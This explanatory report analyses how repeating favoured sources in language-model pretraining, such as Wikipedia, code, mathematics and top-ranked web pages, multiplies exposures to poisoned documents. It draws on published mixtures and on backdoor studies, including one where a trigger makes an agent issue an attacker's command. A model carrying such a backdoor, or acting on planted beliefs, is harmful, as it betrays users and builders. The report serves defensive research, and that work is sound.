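# How repeating favoured data sources multiplies poisoned content in language model pretraining

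## What are data poisoning, training mixtures and upsampling?

Data poisoning is an attack in which somebody writes or alters texts so that a machine learning model trained on them will later behave in a way its builder did not intend. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are vulnerable because they learn from trillions of words, mostly gathered from the public web, and nobody can read them all. Builders combine sources of text in chosen proportions, called the training mixture. They often upsample favoured sources such as Wikipedia, books or mathematics, which means they train the model on them several times. If an upsampled source contains a poisoned document, the model trains on that document several times too.

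### Pretraining and the mixture

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) divides the making of a language model into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. In post-training, the builder uses example conversations and judgements about which answers are better to turn the model into a usable assistant. Most of the untrusted text enters during pretraining. Post-training datasets are smaller, and companies often check them by hand.

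Builders measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An epoch is one full pass through a body of text. A source's pool is all the text a builder has collected from it, before deciding how much to use. The source's mixture weight is the share of all training tokens that comes from it. In their survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) treat the weights as probabilities that add up to one, each being the chance that the next piece of training text comes from a particular source.

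Builders can set the weights in several ways. The simplest is proportional sampling, where a source with twice as much text gets twice the weight, so every source goes through the same number of epochs. If all sources get equal weight, the model must repeat the small ones more often to fill their share. Builders also adjust weights by judgement. Chen and colleagues describe raising the weight of sources with a reputation for quality, with Wikipedia as the standard example. Some methods cap the number of repeats, and others search for good weights by training small trial models first. Builders may also change the weights partway through training, in which case the relevant weight is the average over the whole run.

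### The repetition factor

A mixture weight alone does not reveal how often the model goes through a source. That also depends on the length of the run and the size of the pool. If a run uses *T* tokens in total and a source has weight *w*, the builder draws *wT* tokens from it. Dividing by the *N* tokens in the pool gives the average number of times the model trains on each of them:

*r* = *wT* / *N*

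This is the repetition factor. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and name. A factor of 1 means one pass over the pool on average, a factor above 1 is upsampling, and a factor below 1 leaves some of the pool unused.

Meta's first LLaMA model is old but makes a convenient example, because *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports both the sampling weight and the number of epochs for each data source. The larger versions trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, of which 4.5%, or 63 billion, came from Wikipedia. Dividing 63 billion by the reported 2.45 epochs gives a pool of about 26 billion tokens, covering Wikipedia in 20 languages.

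Books and GitHub code each had a weight of 4.5%, but the books went through 2.23 epochs and the code only 0.64, because the code pool (roughly 98 billion tokens, by the same division) was too large for its share of the run to cover. The main web crawl, a collection of automatically gathered web pages, supplied about fifteen times as many tokens as Wikipedia but went through only 1.10 epochs. So the sources that supply most of a mixture can be different from the sources that a builder repeats.

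The number of passes over a source also depends on the length of the training run. The smaller LLaMA models used the same proportions but stopped at 1 trillion tokens. If the data pool was the same, their training made about 1.75 passes over Wikipedia instead of 2.45.

*r* is an average across the documents in a source. The simplest way to reach an average of 2.45 is two complete passes and a third that stops a little under halfway, so that the model sees some articles three times and the rest twice. A builder can also favour part of a source over the rest, and then the average is a poor guide to how often the model sees any one document.

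### Why builders repeat text

Model builders repeat favoured sources mostly because good text runs out, and repeating it keeps up its share of the training mixture. Larger models call for longer training runs, and a builder can usually find more ordinary web pages to fill them. High-quality text in a particular field is much harder to find, as Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, so its share tends to shrink as runs grow. Using the LLaMA figures, a pool of 26 billion tokens used once makes up a little under 2% of a 1.4-trillion-token run, but only about 0.25% of a 10-trillion-token run. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model could fail to learn any knowledge from a knowledge-dense source once the source's share fell below a threshold.

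Repeating data does little harm to model quality at first. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of five sizes on web text for between 1 and 16 epochs and compared them with models trained only on fresh text. A token on its second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one, and later passes were worth less. A common rule of thumb, which Sedova and colleagues trace to work by Muennighoff and others in 2023, allows up to about four epochs when the whole dataset repeats. A single scarce source can sometimes be repeated more often if the rest of the text stays fresh. In Sedova and colleagues' own experiments, the best repetition factor for the scarce source rose as high as 15 to 20, although Li and colleagues found an optimum of only about five for mathematics, and lower for Wikipedia, code and medical text.

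These experiments used fairly small models, and their results differ on how much repetition it takes to harm performance. In all of them, a second pass over good text did almost no harm. Developers who are short of good text therefore have a strong reason to repeat it, and they make that choice without considering security.

### What a poisoner might want

One of the two main aims of attacks on pretraining data is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. The model otherwise behaves normally, so the backdoor is hard to find with ordinary testing.

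Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the best-known test of how much poisoned text an attack needs. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

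Gibberish is a fairly harmless outcome, and the experiment stopped at the end of pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, then used clean post-training data to turn the model into an agent, a system that carries out commands on a computer. When the trigger resembled an ordinary file path, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts containing the trigger. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5%. The poisoned models did not produce the command on a standard set of clean prompts, and their general ability did not suffer.

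The other aim is belief manipulation, which needs no trigger. The attacker wants the model to favour some claim or product whenever a user asks about it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with product comparisons, such as one printer brand against another, and with false factual claims, such as which of two rivers is longer. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the models were still biased towards the attacker's answer after post-training.

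Later results are less clear-cut. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model preferred the attacker's choice between two companies. At the same poisoning rate, the largest model did so 71.5% of the time after pretraining, against 52.5% for a clean model. After post-training, the gap was under three percentage points. A backdoor may therefore be more durable than a preference of this kind, though the experiments are too different for a firm comparison.

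### The attacker assumed here

The attacker considered here is an outsider who can only put text where builders collect it. Graf and colleagues describe someone with the abilities of an ordinary web user and no access to the builder's code, data or finished model. Hu and colleagues add that the attacker does not know the training mixture. The attacker also cannot choose when the poison appears in training or interfere with post-training. Insiders who can edit a dataset directly are a different and more serious problem, and repetition would hardly matter to them.

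Some people do want to poison training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses and spreads false text for AI companies to collect. It also describes an AI search summary that contained the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But a search tool can pick up a false claim from a live page, so this is weak evidence that anyone has poisoned a model's pretraining.

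Any attempt by such an attacker may fail, because a website may not accept the text, the crawler may miss it, or the builder's filters may remove it. The inclusion probability is the chance that the text gets past all of these. Graf and colleagues estimated it at about 0.13% for comments on web pages by multiplying the chances of success at each stage.

### From documents to exposures

Each time the model trains on a document counts as one exposure. If a source with repetition factor *r* contains *n* poisoned documents, and the builder treats them like the rest of the source, the model gets about *n* × *r* exposures to poison. For example, 100 poisoned documents would have produced about 245 exposures in LLaMA's Wikipedia pool and 110 in its main web crawl.

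The figure of 245 is close to the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues, who had no success with 100. This does not show that 100 documents in Wikipedia would have been enough, because the 250 documents all differed from one another, and a model may learn less from 245 exposures to 100 texts than from 250 separate texts.

Still, their result is the reason to count exposures. If what matters is the number of poisoned documents a model sees, more or less regardless of how much clean text surrounds them, then upsampling deserves attention because it can multiply that number. Repetition would also matter if poison were measured as a percentage of the training data, as in the older view, because repeating a poisoned document raises its share of the tokens by the same factor.

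If a builder keeps a source's weight *w* and pool size *N* constant, the poisoned documents in that source make up the same share of the training tokens however long the run is. The source is repeated *r* = *wT* / *N* times, so doubling the run length *T* doubles the number of times the model sees each poisoned document. Someone who counted each document only once would wrongly expect the poison's share, and the danger, to fall as the run grew. In practice, the weights of scarce sources tend to fall as runs grow, so the real effect is probably smaller. How much smaller depends on choices that builders of commercial models rarely publish.

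The size of the risk therefore depends on the real value of *r*, how much effect each repeated copy has, and an attacker's access to the source. Finding the real value of *r* depends partly on developers disclosing it. It also requires counting copies across pools, because the same article may appear in both a Wikipedia pool and a web crawl, and the factor for either pool alone would then understate how often the model trains on it.

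Suppose each repeat of a poisoned document teaches the model a fraction *v* of what a new one would. If the model sees each of *n* poisoned documents *r* times, the effective dose is *n* × (1 + *v*(*r* − 1)). For the 100 poisoned documents in LLaMA's Wikipedia, the dose is 245 if repeats teach as much as new documents, about 170 if they teach half as much, and 100 if they teach nothing. The measurements by Chai and Xiong cannot determine *v*, because they concern how well a model predicts ordinary text, and learning a backdoor may follow a different pattern.

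An attacker's access to a source can matter more than how often the source is repeated. A source that the model goes through five times is useless to an attacker who cannot add text to it, while a source that anyone can edit may be very useful even with an upsampling factor of 1. Access also depends on timing. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that builders often work from periodic copies of a site such as Wikipedia. Volunteers may undo a malicious edit within minutes, but if a copy is made before then, the edit stays in the training data of anyone who uses that copy.

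## Which sources are repeated, and how often?

LLaMA's builders followed an established practice when they trained the model on a little more than two passes over Wikipedia and books, but less than one over code. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the training of GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT. Over 300 billion training tokens, GPT-3 went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but saw less than half of its filtered web crawl, because the team sampled more heavily from the sources it thought were better. In the same year, Gao, Biderman and colleagues published *The Pile*, a public collection of 22 sources in which some are repeated. One pass over the whole collection includes three passes over English Wikipedia, two over most of the academic sources, and one over code and general web pages.

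Wikipedia had the highest repetition factor in both. Recent mixtures agree much less about Wikipedia, and they repeat code and mathematics more.

### The documented mixtures

Few builders publish both the size of each pool and the number of tokens drawn from it, but three recent reports do. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes Comma, a pair of models trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives token counts for a 6-trillion-token mixture from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of epochs for every dataset behind Soofi S, which was trained on about 27 trillion tokens. A fourth report, *OPEN-1B* (2026), describes a small model whose builders avoided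 repetition.

| Model or dataset | Source | Pool | Used in training | Repetition factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Wikipedia | 3B tokens | 10B | 3.4 |
| GPT-3 | Web crawl | 410B | 180B | 0.44 |
| The Pile | English Wikipedia | 6.4 GiB | 19 GiB | 3.0 |
| The Pile | Code | 95 GiB | 95 GiB | 1.0 |
| Comma (1 trillion tokens) | Open-access books | 3B tokens | 24B | 8.0 |
| Comma | Wikipedia and sister sites | 14B | 92B | 6.4 |
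| Comma | Stack Exchange questions and answers | 22B | 140B | 6.3 |
| Comma | Research papers (peS2o) | 46B | 279B | 6.1 |
| Comma | Code | 65B | 137B | 2.1 |
| Comma | US patents | 165B | 41B | 0.25 |
| Olmo 3 | Mathematics web pages | 34.1B | 152B | 4.5 |
| Olmo 3 | Code | 137B | 409B | 3.0 |
| Olmo 3 | arXiv papers | 21.4B | 50.8B | 2.4 |
| Olmo 3 | Science PDFs | 972B | 805B | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3 | Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69B | 2.51B | 0.68 |
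| Olmo 3 | Web crawl | 8,140B | 4,510B | 0.55 |
| Soofi S | Best tenth of a German web crawl | 61B | 444B | 7.3 |
| Soofi S | English Wikipedia | 10B | 64B | 6.4 |
| Soofi S | Mathematics web pages | 133B | 600B | 4.5 |
| Soofi S | Code from repositories | 305B | 1,110B | 3.6 |
| Soofi S | German Wikipedia | 3.5B | 10B | 2.8 |
| Soofi S | Medium-quality English web pages | 4,277B | 0 | 0 |
| OPEN-1B | All four sources | 450B | 400B | 0.89 |

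The Comma figures combine the main part of training with a short final phase. The Olmo 3 figures cover its main pretraining stage. Ettinger and colleagues also count documents, but their token counts are safer to use. They describe the document counts as unique documents, yet list 526 million code files in the training mix and only 167 million in the pool.

The Soofi S factors are estimates. Droste and colleagues list English Wikipedia at five epochs in the first phase of training and two in the second, but the first phase used about 87% of the text prepared for it and the second used about 104%. Wikipedia's factor is therefore closer to 6.4 (5 × 0.87 + 2 × 1.04) than to 7. The decimal places are also unreliable because the pool sizes come from public dataset descriptions that count tokens in different ways.

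### Wikipedia, code and mathematics

Comma and Soofi S were both trained on more than six passes over English Wikipedia, about twice as many as GPT-3. Olmo 3 was trained on only about two thirds of its Wikipedia pool, close to the 64% used from its pool as a whole. Wikipedia is the standard example of an upsampled source, but in Olmo 3 it was sampled almost exactly in proportion to its size. Code and mathematics got several passes each.

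A possible reason, according to Ettinger and colleagues, is that a small source may make no difference in a run of trillions of tokens, however valuable its text, and is better kept for a later stage of training. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04% of their mixture.

This disagreement makes a large difference to estimates of the danger from a poisoned Wikipedia. If 100 poisoned articles got into each pool, they would produce an average of about 68 exposures in Olmo 3 and about 640 in Comma or Soofi S. An outsider could not have guessed which figure applied to a given project from Wikipedia's reputation alone.

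A longer run can widen the gap further. Kandpal and colleagues aimed to repeat no source more than six times in a run of one trillion tokens. They then trained a two-trillion-token version of Comma by going through the same mixture twice. Open-access books and several other small sources had six passes in the main part and two in the final phase, so doubling the run brought them to 16. Wikipedia and its sister sites reached nearly 13. The team called this much repetition excessive and expected a mixture designed for the longer run to do better. The longer-trained model was still competitive with others of its size and training budget.

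The number of passes over code has changed more consistently. Code had one pass in the Pile and less than one in LLaMA, but two in Comma, three in Olmo 3 and between three and four in Soofi S. There is also far more code than Wikipedia text. Olmo 3, for example, trained on about 160 times as many tokens of code as of Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

Mathematics pages had a repetition factor of about 4.5 in both Olmo 3 and Soofi S, the highest of any source in Olmo 3's pretraining. Olmo 3's mathematics pages came from FineMath, a set of open-web pages from Common Crawl that a quality classifier had selected for their mathematical teaching content.

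Builders also use only part of some large sources and leave others out. Patents were the second-largest source available for Comma, but Kandpal and colleagues gave them a factor of 0.25 because their wording is so unlike ordinary language. If a builder draws a quarter of a source without repeats, a poisoned document there has only about a one-in-four chance of reaching the model. For Soofi S, the builders left out more than 4 trillion tokens of medium-quality web pages because they preferred to repeat better text. A poisoned page in that discarded pool could have affected the model only if another pool also contained it.

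### When one page belongs to two pools

Some mathematics pages in Soofi S probably appear in two overlapping sets. If so, the model trained on those pages more often than the table shows. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), a report by the chip maker Nvidia on one of its models, describes a 133-billion-token set of mathematics pages and a 52-billion-token subset of the best ones. Droste and colleagues list two sets with matching descriptions and sizes on separate lines, each with four epochs in the first phase and one in the second.

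The sizes suggest that the larger set still contains the smaller one. If it does, the model trained on the best mathematics pages about nine times, twice as often as either line implies. Olmo 3 could have a similar overlap, because a page in FineMath could also appear in the main web crawl, where builders can also repeat the highest-rated pages.

Even if a builder avoids repeating any source, a page can be repeated when two sources contain it. *OPEN-1B* weighted each source by its size on disk, so that a run of 400 billion tokens got 89% of the way through them all without repeating documents within a source. But the mixture includes DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, two general collections of web pages from Common Crawl. A page in both could still come up twice unless one copy was removed.

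### Heavier use of curated text late in training

The factors in the table are totals for a run or a stage, and the passes may not be spread evenly. Many builders use more of their best text towards the end of training. Nvidia trained Nemotron Nano 2 on 20 trillion tokens in three phases. It started with a varied mixture, then switched at the 60% and 90% points to mixtures made up mainly of high-quality sources such as Wikipedia. In Comma's final phase, the share of open-access books rose from 1.8% to 16%, and the share of Wikipedia and its sister sites rose from 8.6% to 15.3%.

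A source can have fewer passes in a late training phase than in an earlier one and still make up a larger share of the data. Soofi S had five nominal passes over English Wikipedia in the first phase and two in the second, but the second phase was much shorter, so Wikipedia's share rose from 0.22% to 0.32%. A model would therefore be trained on a poisoned article from such a source at shorter intervals near the end of training.

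### How builders choose the weights

Some builders set the weights by hand, guided by experiments. For Comma, Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters on each of the larger sources and tested each model. They then raised the weights of the sources that produced good models and lowered the others. The small sources were too small to test this way, so the team assumed they were good and repeated most of them six times. The team also tried an automatic method, which did no better.

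Under that assumption, a small source can get the largest repetition factor without anyone having measured whether its text helps the model. An attacker also needs fewer poisoned documents to make up a given fraction of a small source.

For Nemotron Nano 2, Nvidia gave sources of similar quality similar weights and better sources higher weights. At equal weights, a smaller source is repeated more often than a larger one, so this approach can produce very uneven repetition without anyone directly choosing how often to repeat each source.

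Other builders choose the weights using the results of many small trials. Ettinger and colleagues trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens from a different mixture. They tested every model on a range of tasks and, for each task, fitted a statistical model that predicted the score from the mixture weights. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average score.

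When the team's tests put more emphasis on question answering, mathematics or coding, the method produced a mixture that favoured that ability. It also adjusted the balance within sources, for instance by favouring Python over Java. Some Python files in Olmo 3 may therefore have had more than the average of three passes.

The search also had to obey a cap of roughly four to seven repeats for any part of the mixture. If the cap is *k*, a source with *N* tokens in a run of *T* tokens can have a weight of at most

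*w* = *kN* / *T*

With a cap of seven passes, Wikipedia and Wikibooks could have filled about 0.43% of Olmo 3's mixture. They filled a tenth of that, so the cap does not explain why they were repeated so little. Mathematics got 4.5 passes, enough that the cap may have limited its repetition.

A cap on repetition is needed because small trials are a poor test of its harm. Each Olmo 3 trial used 3 billion tokens, fewer than even the smallest source contained, so no source had to be repeated. In the full run, the same weights could have required many passes over some sources.

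In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed ordinary web pages with a small set of Wikipedia's best articles, about 117 million tokens, to find the proportions that gave the lowest prediction error on similar articles. The best share for the Wikipedia text fell as training runs grew longer, because longer runs repeated it more times. A builder who chose the share from a short run could therefore set it too high for a long one.

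For their largest model, with 1.17 billion parameters, a trial one sixteenth as long as the full run gave an answer that was wrong by 85 percentage points. It recommended far too much Wikipedia. The team then shrank the pools to a sixteenth of their size as well, which leaves the repetition factor unchanged:

*w*(*T*/16) / (*N*/16) = *wT* / *N*

Matching the repetition in this way reduced the error to 10 percentage points. In a similar test with medical abstracts instead of Wikipedia articles, the error fell from 70 points to 15.

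Zhou and colleagues used small models and a two-source mixture, and they judged success only on text like the scarce source. But at any scale, a builder who copies the mixture weights from a short trial to a run 16 times as long, using the same pools, also makes the model see any poisoned document 16 times as often. Builders cap repetition to protect the quality of their models, but a cap also limits how many times upsampling can repeat a poisoned document within one pool.

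Some trials vary only part of the mixture. The Soofi S team kept the English text fixed and compared 12 ways of filling the rest, mostly with German, in runs of 100 billion tokens. The winning mixture combined several kinds of German source and guided the choice of German data, but the team still had to decide how many epochs each source would get in a run more than 200 times as long.

Some builders change the weights during training. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose mixture began with 19 datasets and changed continuously over 12.5 trillion tokens. A repetition factor calculated from the starting weights alone could therefore be badly wrong for any of the model's sources.

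### Small languages

Builders of multilingual models face a similar problem of scarcity. Proportional sampling would leave a language with little text almost out of training, while equal weights would mean repeating the smallest languages an enormous number of times. A common compromise is to raise the size of each language's pool to a power below 1 before working out the weights:

*w*ᵢ = *N*ᵢ^α / Σ *N*ⱼ^α

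*N*ᵢ is the number of tokens in language *i*, and the sum is over all languages. Sampling is proportional to size when α = 1 and gives all languages equal weight when α = 0.

Suppose a builder has 1,000 billion tokens in one language and 10 billion in another, and trains on 550 billion in total. With proportional sampling, the model would see 54% of each pool. With α = 0.5, the builder samples in proportion to the square roots of the pool sizes, which differ by a factor of 10 instead of 100. The larger pool then supplies 500 billion tokens and the smaller one 50 billion, so the model sees half of the larger pool but goes through the smaller one five times.

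A lower power has a stronger effect. With α = 0.3, the small language supplies about 110 billion tokens and gets 11 passes, while the large one gets 0.44. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2021) also tried 0.2 and 0.7 before choosing 0.3 for *mT5*, a model that covers about 100 languages.

Under this rule, the repetition factor *wT* / *N* is proportional to *N*^(α − 1). When α is below 1, the languages with the least text get the most repetition, unless the builder also sets a cap. This affects security because a small language's Wikipedia may have few volunteers to notice a bad edit.

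The Soofi S data mix favours German without using such a formula. German makes up 7.2% of the first phase and 15.3% of the second, compared with 5% for all languages other than English in the Nvidia recipe its makers started from. In the first phase, German text averaged 2.3 nominal passes, against 1.4 for the whole pool.

The extra repetition varied across German sources. The best tenth of one German web crawl had 8.4 nominal passes in the first phase, while German Wikipedia had only two, fewer than English Wikipedia's five. In the second phase, the team replaced that crawl with a newer version and relied more on machine translations from English. We therefore can't tell which sources a builder repeated just from knowing which language it favoured.

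### What developers do not disclose

Most developers publish far less than this. Droste and colleagues complain that most developers of downloadable models disclose little about their training data beyond a total token count. Developers of closed models can disclose even less. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of how the company had built its dataset.

A published mixture weight helps in estimating how often a source is repeated, but the pool size still has to be guessed. For Nemotron 3 Nano, a later Nvidia model, Droste and colleagues quote a Wikipedia share of 0.6% in the first phase, or 60 billion of every 10 trillion tokens. If the pool were English Wikipedia at the size Soofi S used, about 10 billion tokens, the model would go through it six times for every 10 trillion training tokens. The number of passes would be lower if the pool also contained other languages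 or other versions of the same articles.

Outsiders sometimes know which data sources a model was trained on but not how often each was repeated. About 70% of Motif 3's training data comes from collections that Nvidia has released publicly, and Soofi S draws heavily on the same family of datasets. A poisoned document in a shared collection could therefore reach models from several developers, and each developer's sampling weights would determine how often its own model trains on that document.

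The documented mixtures give only a rough range for how often a closed model repeats a source. Their repetition factors for English Wikipedia run from 0.68 in Olmo 3 to nearly 13 in the longer Comma run, and a closed model's factor could fall outside that range. A developer could narrow the range considerably by publishing the pool size and number of training tokens for each source, without releasing any of the text.

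## Can ordinary web pages be repeated too?

Builders of recent models often repeat ordinary web pages, sometimes more than they repeat Wikipedia. An average for the whole web crawl hides this. Olmo 3's builders threw away a large part of their crawl and could use the pages they liked best up to seven times, but the repetition factor for the whole crawl was 0.55, or less than one use per page.

Sampling web pages by quality is an old idea. *GLaM* (2021) used a classifier trained to tell Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites from other pages. It sampled pages according to their scores, including some low-scoring ones in case the classifier was biased. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) divided Common Crawl into 20 quality buckets and compared them by continuing to train a partly trained model on mixtures that each drew 34% of their text from one bucket. The top bucket did far better than any other,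 while several of the lower buckets performed about equally. Such a result gives builders a reason to repeat the best pages instead of adding more of the next best.

### How Olmo 3's builders removed copies

Crawlers revisit the same sites for years, and sites copy each other, so a raw crawl contains many copies of some pages. Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024. Basic filters for length, spam, language and the like left 38.7 billion documents. The team then removed duplicates in three rounds:

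1. **Identical documents.** They computed a short code from each text, kept one document per code, and were left with 12.8 billion.
2. **Nearly identical documents.** They looked for documents that shared about 80% of their short word sequences and kept only the most recently crawled one in each group. This left 9.8 billion.
3. **Repeated passages.** They cut passages of 500 bytes or more that occurred in several places, keeping at least one occurrence of each. This removed 14% of the remaining text and left 9.7 billion documents.

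If an attacker had put one text on 50 websites, the first round would have reduced it to a single document. In the second round, the team split the documents into 32 parts to save computing time and compared them only within each part, so near-copies in different parts could both survive.

Keeping the newest version of a page removes poisoned content if the site's owner has since cleaned up the page, but if somebody has recently tampered with it, the altered version can replace years of clean ones.

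Earlier work had found that pages with more copies tend to be slightly better, so Ettinger and colleagues knew that removing the copies would lose information. They removed them anyway so that they could choose which pages to repeat.

### How they added repetition back

The team next used software to sort the pages into 24 topics, such as politics, health and software development. In a test, it assigned the right topic about three quarters of the time. A quality classifier scored every page, and the team divided each topic into 20 bands of 5% by score, so each page was ranked only against pages assigned to the same topic.

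For each topic, the team then drew an upsampling curve, which sets how many times the model sees a page of a given quality:

*f*(*x*) = 0 if *x* < *a*

*f*(*x*) = *C*(*x* − *a*)^*p* · e^(*λ*(*x* − *a*)) if *x* ≥ *a*

Here *x* is the page's quality rank within its topic, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The team set *a* to 0.4 for every topic, which discards the bottom 40%. The values of *p* and *λ* control how steeply the curve rises, and *C* scales its height.

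The area under the curve is the topic's average repetition factor. The team already knew the required average from the length of the run and the share they wanted the topic to have. They searched for a curve with that area whose top band averaged no more than seven passes. In their illustrated example, the top 5% of pages reach that cap.

Seven passes was the maximum, and many topics may have stayed below it. In a topic with the crawl's overall average of 0.55 passes, the top band would get about 1.8 passes if the curve rose in a straight line from the cut-off. If the curve were steep enough to reach the cap, the top band would get seven passes and supply 63% of the topic's training tokens. Both curves are consistent with the average, but researchers could count the real copies because the Allen Institute has released the training mixture. Topics that the team favoured, such as science and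 software development, had higher averages and more room for repetition.

### Does it make better models?

Ettinger and colleagues compared their curve with flat filtering, in which a builder keeps the best pages and repeats them all equally. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and shrank the pools so that the flat-filtered pages repeated as often as they would in the full run. The scores measure how badly each model predicted the correct answers to test questions, so lower is better.

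| Web pages used | Passes over them | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.1 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30% | 1.8 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10% | 5.6 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5% | 11.1 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Rising curve | Varies by band | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

The rising curve scored highest on all three groups of tests, with a much larger lead in mathematics and code than in question answering. Repeating only the top 5% gave the worst question-answering score, probably because the model saw too little variety in 11 passes over so little text. The models are small and the team reports one result per setting, but the gaps are large enough to explain why other builders have adopted the method.

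### A top-ranked page and a Wikipedia article

Olmo 3's training used only about two thirds of its Wikipedia pool, so a web page used seven times would have had about ten times the exposure of an average Wikipedia article. With the gentler curve, the ratio would still be about 2.6. So 100 poisoned pages in the top band would have produced between 180 and 700 exposures, compared with about 68 for 100 poisoned Wikipedia articles.

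The top band also contains roughly 400 billion tokens, over 100 times as many as the Wikipedia pool, and comes from sites with every kind of owner. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found, the clean text gives little protection. If each repeat counts as much as a new document, 36 poisoned pages repeated seven times would match the 250 documents that their attack needed.

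However, for a poisoned page with a random quality rank, the expected number of exposures is still only 0.55. The curve increases exposures for high-scoring pages and reduces them for low-scoring ones, without raising the average. The danger therefore depends on how poisoned pages score, which the repetition factors don't show.

A high score is no evidence that a page is honest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) studied classifiers that separate a small set of good documents from a large ordinary set, and concluded that the scores mostly reflect similarity to the good documents in style or subject. A false or malicious page can resemble them in both.

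Classifiers also disagree with each other. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open model from the company Reflection, tested how well three classifiers ranked web pages that a language model judged worth keeping above the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two widely used public classifiers scored 0.60 and 0.66. Reflection's own classifier scored 0.95, but it had the advantage of being trained on the same language model's judgments. One builder might therefore put a page in the top band that another would discard, which makes it hard for an outsider to predict which pages will be repeated.

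### How common is this?

Several other builders repeat their best web pages, though the number of passes varies:

- **Beam** used 8.3 trillion tokens of English web text from a pool of 5.5 trillion, an average of 1.5 passes. Its builders kept the top nine of 20 quality bands and capped repetition at about two passes.
- **GLM-4.5**, a Chinese model, had more than 3.2 passes over its top bucket of web pages and none over the lowest, according to *GLM-4.5* (2025).
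- **Loopie**, a pair of smaller models, had four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text in its first training stage, as *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports.
- **Soofi S** had between two and six nominal passes over its better English web pages in its first phase, according to Droste and colleagues.

Beam is the closest to Olmo 3 because its builders adopted the same kind of curve. When they compared the curve with even sampling of the same nine bands, it gave the same benefit as about 10% more computing power. The best number of bands to keep grew from three in their smallest trials to six in their largest, so they chose nine for the real run, which would be much longer.

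That choice happens to reduce the risk from poisoning. With a cap of about two, 100 poisoned pages in one of Beam's top bands would produce at most about 200 exposures, compared with 700 at Olmo 3's cap. Beam's builders also removed duplicates across the whole mixture, so a page in two sources should not have been repeated as part of both.

### Copies as a sign of quality

Some builders decide what to repeat based on how many copies of a document they find. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, trained on about 12 trillion tokens. Its builders removed duplicates from 99 Common Crawl snapshots, recorded how many copies of each document they had found, and weighted the remaining copy based on that number.

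| Copies found | Weight | Share of K2-V2's English web text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 2–5 | 3 | 32.5% |
| 6–100 | 5 | 32.0% |
| 101–1,000 | 8 | 0.6% |
| Over 1,000 | 10 | 0.01% |

The weight of 1 for a single copy is implied. The builders' description puts a document with exactly five copies in two bands, but their table of the mixture starts the next band at six. The shares are sums of that table's figures for ordinary and high-quality web pages. These weights affected most of the English web text used in training, since about 65% of it came from documents with more than one copy.

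The weights are relative, so they do not directly give the number of passes. K2-V2's builders also favoured a high-quality subset of the crawl, which had 695 billion words and made up 27% of the mixture. At about 1.3 tokens per English word, the subset was repeated for between three and four passes on average, while the rest of the crawl had about one. If the copy weights applied in proportion within the subset, a page with 6 to 100 copies would have had about seven passes, similar to Olmo 3's cap.

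The weights are based on the idea that people keep useful pages online. A page that stays up for years appears in many snapshots, and K2-V2's builders call the number of years it lasts a simple but effective sign of quality. Their inspection supports this for small groups of copies, which were often pages updated over the years, such as staff lists. Groups of 1,000 or more copies were usually boilerplate, such as disclaimers and terms of use. These large groups got the highest weight, but there was too little of this text to make much difference to the model.

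Weighting by copies partly undoes the deduplication of poisoned text. Fifty copies of one page become a single document, which then gets five times the weight of a page found once. The scheme still helps against mass copying, because 2,000 copies get a weight of only 10. But a page found twice gets a weight of three, which is more than if the builders had left both copies in.

K2-V2's developers counted near-duplicates as copies and generally kept the newest version, so a recently poisoned page could gain weight from its earlier, clean versions.

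### A different weighting in FineWeb2

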